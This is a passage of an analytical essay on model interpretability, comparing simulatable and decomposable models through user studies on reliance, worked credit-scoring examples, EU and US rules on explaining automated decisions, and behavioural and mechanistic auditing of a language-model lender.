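Bell and colleagues go further and conclude that black boxes may be as explainable as interpretable models. They found no significant difference between the two groups on either task, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. But in the housing study, people anticipated the tree's output significantly better than that of the black box without SHAP (p < 0.001). Neither version of the black box was significantly better than the tree in either study. Participants could also name the most important feature partly by reading information that everyone had received, and the researchers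 admit that the wording confused some people, who named the most important feature for the particular student or house instead. The results are good evidence that diagrams can distract people, but weaker evidence that a black box is just as easy to understand.

### Making the mistake itself visible

Studies of post-hoc explanations similarly show that additional information can make advice more persuasive without making it easier to judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people labelled material with help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments had less than half the odds of giving the correct label that people working alone had. The drop was not significant when they saw only the AI's overall judgment. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations listing the important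 features increased reliance whether or not the AI was right. Explanations based on similar examples worked better, because they increased participants' reliance on correct advice without reducing their accuracy when the advice was wrong.

The evidence is mixed. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists one study in which people detected wrong predictions at a high rate, one in which they detected about half, and one in which explanations made them worse at detecting them. The effect of a model's size also depends on the task. An experiment in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found that the simplest explanation method worked best, but the number of features had no detectable effect on whether people could tell which model was more accurate.

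Explanations seem to help most when they expose the error directly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), an AI suggested routes through a maze, and some of its explanations used blue to highlight where a faulty route crossed a wall. People relied on wrong answers less with these explanations than with less obvious ones. This comparison included only 31 people, but the result agrees with the effect of the red message about bathrooms. In both cases, people rejected bad advice once they could see what was wrong with it. Running the model or knowing what its parts mean does not automatically expose the error.

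### The case for simple models in medicine

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, gives the clearest reason to expect that knowing what a model's parts mean helps people catch its mistakes. A clinician who doesn't know which predictors a model uses, or whether they agree with medical knowledge, can't tell when to override it. His example is a set of models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A doctor who knew this would expect failures at a hospital that takes its X-rays differently.

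This argument concerns decomposability more than simulatability. The doctor needs to know that the model responds to shoulder position and that shoulder position has nothing to do with the disease, but doesn't need to work through the calculation. Grote distinguishes a strong version of interpretability by design, which uses simple models throughout, from a moderate version, which combines deep learning with interpretable components. He doubts that the strong version is always feasible and prefers the moderate one. His example, a neural network that nobody could run by hand, examines mammograms using case-based reasoning modelled on that of radiologists.

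His defence is conditional. He holds that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in a new hospital, and that any remedy must account for clinicians' limited time and mental load. He also points out that some models are far more accurate than clinicians, for example at predicting kidney failure from many variables. Overriding such a model will often be a mistake, even when the clinician understands its inputs.

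Knowing what a model uses may be necessary for recognising some of its errors, but the apartment experiments show that people can have this knowledge and fail to apply it to the case in front of them. The expert who found the dangerous weight on asthma was examining the model rather than treating a patient. Grote's argument is therefore stronger for checking a model before a hospital adopts it than for making decisions about individual patients.

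### The missing comparison

These studies support the limited conclusion that simulatability, in the form of a small model with visible weights, helps people predict the model's output but hasn't reliably led them to follow good predictions or correct bad ones. They show almost nothing about whether decomposability affects reliance, because the naming experiment varied how meaningful the features were but included no advice, while the experiments with advice used only familiar features. The child-welfare screeners' complaints suggest that confusing features reduce confidence, but they don't show whether clearer features would have helped the screeners catch wrong scores.

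The feature-name experiment proposed earlier could fill the gap if participants also saw the model's predictions, some of them badly wrong, and could follow or override them. Every participant would need the same plain description of the apartment, because someone who doesn't know that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom can't notice that this is odd. Only the display of the model would differ between groups, with one group seeing a weight of $350,000 on "bathrooms" and the other seeing it on "column 17".

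If the group that saw "bathrooms" corrected the inflated price more often than the group that saw "column 17", knowing what the model's parts mean would have helped them catch its mistake. The opposite could also happen, because people might accept $350,000 for a bathroom, which sounds like a reason, and be more suspicious of $350,000 for column 17.

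## What auditors, courts and affected people need from a model

Auditors and courts can spend days on a model or a single decision instead of judging one apartment after another. The researchers worked this way when they searched for apartments on which their own model would fail. Someone refused a loan may have less expertise but has a strong reason to examine the decision. Some of these people's tasks require a calculation they can repeat, and others require a model whose parts they can understand.

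| Task | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Recomputing a disputed score | A calculation that an outsider can repeat, by hand or on a computer |
| Finding a forbidden input or a stand-in for one | Meaningful inputs, and data on how their values differ between groups |
| Judging whether a reason is acceptable | Meaningful inputs and weights |
| Foreseeing failure when the data change | Meaningful inputs, and knowledge of how people record them |
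| Contesting a decision | Facts the person can check and reasons they can dispute |

### One refusal under two models

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 550 on this model:

score = 620 − (40 × missed payments in the last two years) − (2 × debt as a percentage of yearly income) + (5 × years at current address)

An applicant with one missed payment, debts of 35% of her income and two years at her address gets 620 − 40 − 70 + 10 = 520, so the lender refuses her.

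A second lender has the same cut-off but feeds her bank records into a neural network, which turns them into an embedding. A sparse linear model then uses three of its coordinates:

score = 600 − (30 × coordinate 1) + (20 × coordinate 2) − (10 × coordinate 3)

Her values are 2, 0.5 and 3, which give 600 − 60 + 10 − 30 = 520, and she gets a second refusal. Both models take six steps to run once they have their inputs.

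The applicant says the missed payment was her bank's mistake. With the first model, she can remove it herself and get 560, which is enough for the loan. With the second, she can confirm that the three coordinates give 520, but the formula doesn't show how the missed payment affected them. Someone has to correct the bank records and run the network again. An auditor with access to the network could do this on a computer without understanding how the network works, so recomputing a score requires access more than simulatability. The advantage of a model people can run by hand is that the applicant doesn't depend on the lender's software.

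Sparsity also leaves fewer inputs to check. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the COMPAS risk score needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With exactly 130 inputs and independent errors, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for three inputs. The second lender doesn't get this benefit, because its three coordinates may summarise hundreds of recorded payments, any of which could be wrong.

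Checking the first model for forbidden inputs is easy. US lenders may not discriminate by race, sex or national origin, among other things, and anyone can see that the formula contains none of these. But years at the current address could stand in for national origin. If applicants born abroad have spent an average of one year at their address and everyone else nine, the first group scores 8 × 5 = 40 points lower on this feature on average, the same as the penalty for a missed payment. An auditor could suspect this problem from the feature's name and confirm it with data on the applicants.

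An auditor who knows where applicants were born can run the same check on the second model. If coordinate 2 averages 1 in the first group and 3 in the other, it lowers the first group's average score by 20 × 2 = 40 points relative to the other's. The auditor can therefore measure the gap between groups even when a feature is opaque, but can't tell what the gap consists of. Coordinate 2 might reflect people's savings, which a lender could defend using, or the money they send to relatives abroad, which would be much harder to defend. An auditor without data on birthplace can still get an idea of where to look from a name like "years at current address", but not from "coordinate 2".

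To judge whether a reason is acceptable, people need to know what each parameter represents. Lipton introduces the question about a model's parts in these terms. A judge might accept a missed payment as a reason to refuse a loan but reject a short stay at an address, since people often move for work. Nobody can judge coordinate 1 this way. The arithmetic shows that it lowered the applicant's score by 60 points, but not whether it should have. Even when a feature is meaningful, the judge still has to find out whether it predicts default and whether the lender may use it.

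Suppose the government lets borrowers suspend payments during a recession, and credit records don't count suspended payments as missed. Anyone who reads the first formula can foresee that some scores will be 40 points higher for each suspended payment, although the borrowers are no safer. The second lender's analysts can't tell from their formula whether coordinate 1 will rise or fall. They could test the effect by altering old bank records and running the network on them, but only if someone thinks of this change beforehand.

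If the applicant contests the refusal under the first model, she can dispute the missed payment, object to the use of her address, or offer to reduce her debts from 35% to 20% of her income, which would add 30 points and bring her to exactly 550. She can also mention facts the model leaves out. A loan officer who sees that the model has no feature for savings knows that her savings account is new information. Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, which doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account. Judges have to add that themselves, and she suspects many don't know this.

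With the second model, the applicant could learn that lowering coordinate 1 from 2 to 1 would get her the loan, but not how to lower it. The lender could instead rerun the network without the missed payment in her records and tell her that the loan would then have been approved. She could contest that explanation even if nobody knew what any coordinate meant, because she understands what a missed payment is. An applicant can therefore contest a decision without a decomposable model, but she needs an explanation in terms of facts she recognises.

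### A formula is not an explanation in EU law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people significantly affected by a fully automated decision have the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to contest the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information must contain.

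A mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score it sent her indicated very good credit, so its explanation didn't match the assessment behind the refusal.

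An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what the agency should disclose:

- the personal data it had processed;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. This is close to a request for simulatability, since the list would let CK recompute her own score.

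The Court of Justice, however, ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the requirement, because neither is "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the calculation is complex, in a way that lets CK understand which of her personal data it used. The Court added that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

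It based this on the purpose of the right. People need the information mainly to express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

The Court therefore asks for something between the two notions of transparency. An explanation has to connect the result to personal data that CK can recognise, but it doesn't have to let her repeat the calculation or give a meaning for every parameter. The second lender's formula is as short as the first's, but the applicant couldn't tell from it which of her data had counted. The Court rejected only the "mere communication" of a complex formula, so the first lender's formula might well be acceptable with a sentence or two of explanation.

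A clear explanation can be false, as CK's case suggests, so someone may still need to recompute the score. The Court treats the accuracy of CK's data as a matter for her general right to see them. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. An authority that received the formula could presumably also use it to check the explanation, so the most detailed information would go to the people best able to use it.

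Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems, has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and in that person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it isn't limited to fully automated decisions. It doesn't require a reproducible calculation or a meaning for every part of the model. The organisation that uses the system has to explain the decision, including what people did with the score. The applicant could ask, for instance, whether a loan officer looked at her file or simply followed the model.

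It is doubtful whether she could already rely on this right in late 2026. Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, that law kept the general date but postponed certain obligations and categories of system, and set new deadlines for high-risk AI. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 depends on that category, so the delay may leave it without practical effect for credit decisions until the new deadlines pass, even if the amending law did not postpone the article itself.

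### Specific reasons in US credit law

Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a lender that refuses consumer credit must generally give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. The lender must include the main reasons, and saying that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" isn't enough.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must also disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

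The commentary suggests two ways to choose the main reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Here is how this might work for the first lender:

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
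| Missed payments | −40 | −20 | 20 | −16 | 24 |
| Debt | −70 | −60 | 10 | −50 | 20 |
| Years at address | +10 | +15 | 5 | +40 | 30 |

The first method gives the missed payment as the main reason, and the second gives the time at her address. Both methods are acceptable, so the model doesn't determine a single main reason, even though it is as easy to run and read as a model can be. The lender could avoid the problem by listing all three features. With 30 features it would have to choose, since the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

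The second lender could do the same subtraction and might find that coordinate 1 was the main reason. "Coordinate 1" accurately names a factor in the score, but it can hardly count as a specific reason, because an applicant wouldn't know what it means, as they would with the age of a car. "Insufficient savings" would be specific but inaccurate if the coordinate also reflected other things. The Federal Reserve's parallel commentary, in a copy on CustomsMobile, says that ticking the closest reason on a standard form is not enough. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

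The US rule thus requires meaningful inputs, which are one part of decomposability, but not meaningful weights or a calculation the applicant can repeat. This fits the rule's purpose. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Collazo, 2021) quotes a passage from the legislative history in which legislators hoped that lenders who had to give reasons would be less likely to discriminate, and that applicants would learn where their credit fell short.

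The duty still applies to complex models in late 2026, but with less guidance. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on the duty, one about complex algorithms and one about the use of standard forms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation and the official commentary remain in place.

### Constraints that come from the subject

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that are interpretable from the start, not on black boxes with explanations added afterwards. In her view, an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject. She doesn't equate interpretability with sparsity, which she says is often useful for tabular data but makes no sense for the pixels of an image.

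One such restriction is monotonicity, under which the prediction may move in only one direction as a feature increases. A lender could require that an extra missed payment never raise an applicant's score. If the training procedure guarantees this, an auditor can rely on it for every possible applicant without running the model or reading its other parts. But an expert has to know which direction is sensible, which is possible only for meaningful inputs such as missed payments, and not for coordinate 1.

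Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. An additive model that needed no separate explanation performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. A list of three rules predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. The first rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, so an auditor can immediately see that the model uses sex. Rudin suggests that the law could ban black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

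Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for data that already have meaningful features, as credit records do. She hypothesizes that good interpretable models exist for other kinds of data too, because data often allow many different models of similar accuracy, and some of them are probably simple. But she acknowledges that such models can be hard to find. They also don't help if the owner keeps them secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it.

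She also describes a kind of model that is too large to read but whose decisions can still be explained briefly. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least one recent late payment and a high share of accounts in arrears". An applicant who meets that condition has a complete and accurate reason for her refusal, whatever the other conditions are. The reason justifies the refusal but may not help her reverse it, because if she also meets a second condition, dealing with the first won't get her the loan.

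Rudin has a related objection to telling people only what change would have led to approval. There are usually several possible changes, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for a particular applicant. Paying off a debt may be easier than finding a better job for one person and harder for another. The first lender's formula avoids this problem because the applicant can work out the effect of any combination of changes herself.

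### Testing outcomes instead

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether people need interpretable models at all. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. If there are other ways to achieve those goals, insisting on interpretability rules them out for no good reason. For discrimination, the obvious alternative is to test outcomes. An auditor can compare refusal rates for men and women with similar repayment records without knowing anything about the model's parts.

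Krishnan also denies that explaining how a network produced an answer would justify the answer. In a summary under the same title, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her comparison with a person who is asked for their reasons and describes how their neurons are firing. Her point seems right, and it is a good argument against relying on simulatability. The second lender's applicant can follow the whole calculation from the coordinates to her score and still lack a reason for the refusal. The argument is weaker against decomposability, since "you missed a payment" is both a cause of the score and a reason that people can debate.

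Outcome tests work well for some of the five tasks. They can reveal unequal treatment that nobody would notice from a list of features, including the combined effect of many weak stand-ins. They can also show that a model has begun to fail, though usually only after the data have changed. But an applicant can't learn from a refusal rate whether the lender used a false record or an unacceptable reason in her case. To find out, someone has to rerun the model on her data, examine its parts or decide the case afresh. Krishnan's argument is compatible with this, and she says it isn't a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

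Outcome tests can also mislead people about what a model uses. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded from the linear model's weight on race that COMPAS was biased. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, whose effects the linear model might not have captured properly because COMPAS appears to be non-linear. Which explanation is correct matters to someone who has to prove that the company behind COMPAS used race, but it may not matter to someone who cares only about unequal results.

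This distinction now matters more in US credit law. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026, states that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims, which allege that a neutral policy disproportionately harms one group. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral feature as a proxy for a protected characteristic. On the CFPB's reading, a gap of 40 points between groups no longer establishes a violation of the Act by itself. An investigator also needs evidence of what the lender used and why, which is easier to find when the model's features are meaningful.

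Outcome tests retain some legal force. Disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B rulemaking finalized*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says that courts might not accept the CFPB's interpretation.

### When nobody can run the model by hand

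Suppose a third lender uses a large language model to read application letters and bank records. Nobody can work through its calculations by hand, but an auditor with full access can rerun it and may be able to label some of its internal units. Say one unit activates whenever a letter mentions a foreign country. The auditor switches it off, reruns 10,000 past applications and finds that 150 decisions change. This is good evidence that the unit affects decisions, and the 150 files show whom it affects.

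If no decisions changed, the auditor couldn't conclude that the model ignores applicants' origins. Other units might carry the same information through surnames or bank names. A small circuit that seems to explain the decisions might also work differently from the full network, as Drori found with pronouns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that one can define precisely how well an explanation fits a network. An auditor could then reject explanations that fit badly, but would learn little about unexamined units from an explanation that fits one unit well.

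Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider this a general weakness of explaining networks piece by piece. They think safety requires understanding how the whole system is organised, and they recommend that researchers pursue this understanding with coordinated strategies like those biologists use. A credit auditor may not need it to check whether one fact affected one decision, since the auditor can rerun that decision. But an auditor does need something like it to judge whether the model will behave acceptably for all future applicants.

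Behavioural tests run the whole model, so they include the effects of every unit, labelled or not. The auditor might take 1,000 randomly chosen applications, change only the applicant's surname and see whether any decision changes. If none does, the true rate of such changes is probably below 0.3%, since a rate of 0.3% would produce no changes in the sample only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). A rate of 0.3% could still affect 3,000 people a year at a lender that receives a million applications.

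The result also holds only for surnames, and only for applications like those in the sample. The model's output could still depend on a foreign bank or a short stay at an address. The auditor can't test every combination of facts, because even 30 yes-or-no facts can be combined in more than a billion ways.

Labelled units can help the auditor choose what to test. If a unit responds to foreign countries, the auditor could vary the applicant's bank and previous address as well as the surname, including in rare kinds of application that a random sample might miss. The tests would then show whether what the label describes affects decisions. Both methods would miss a stand-in that no labelled unit suggested and no test happened to vary.
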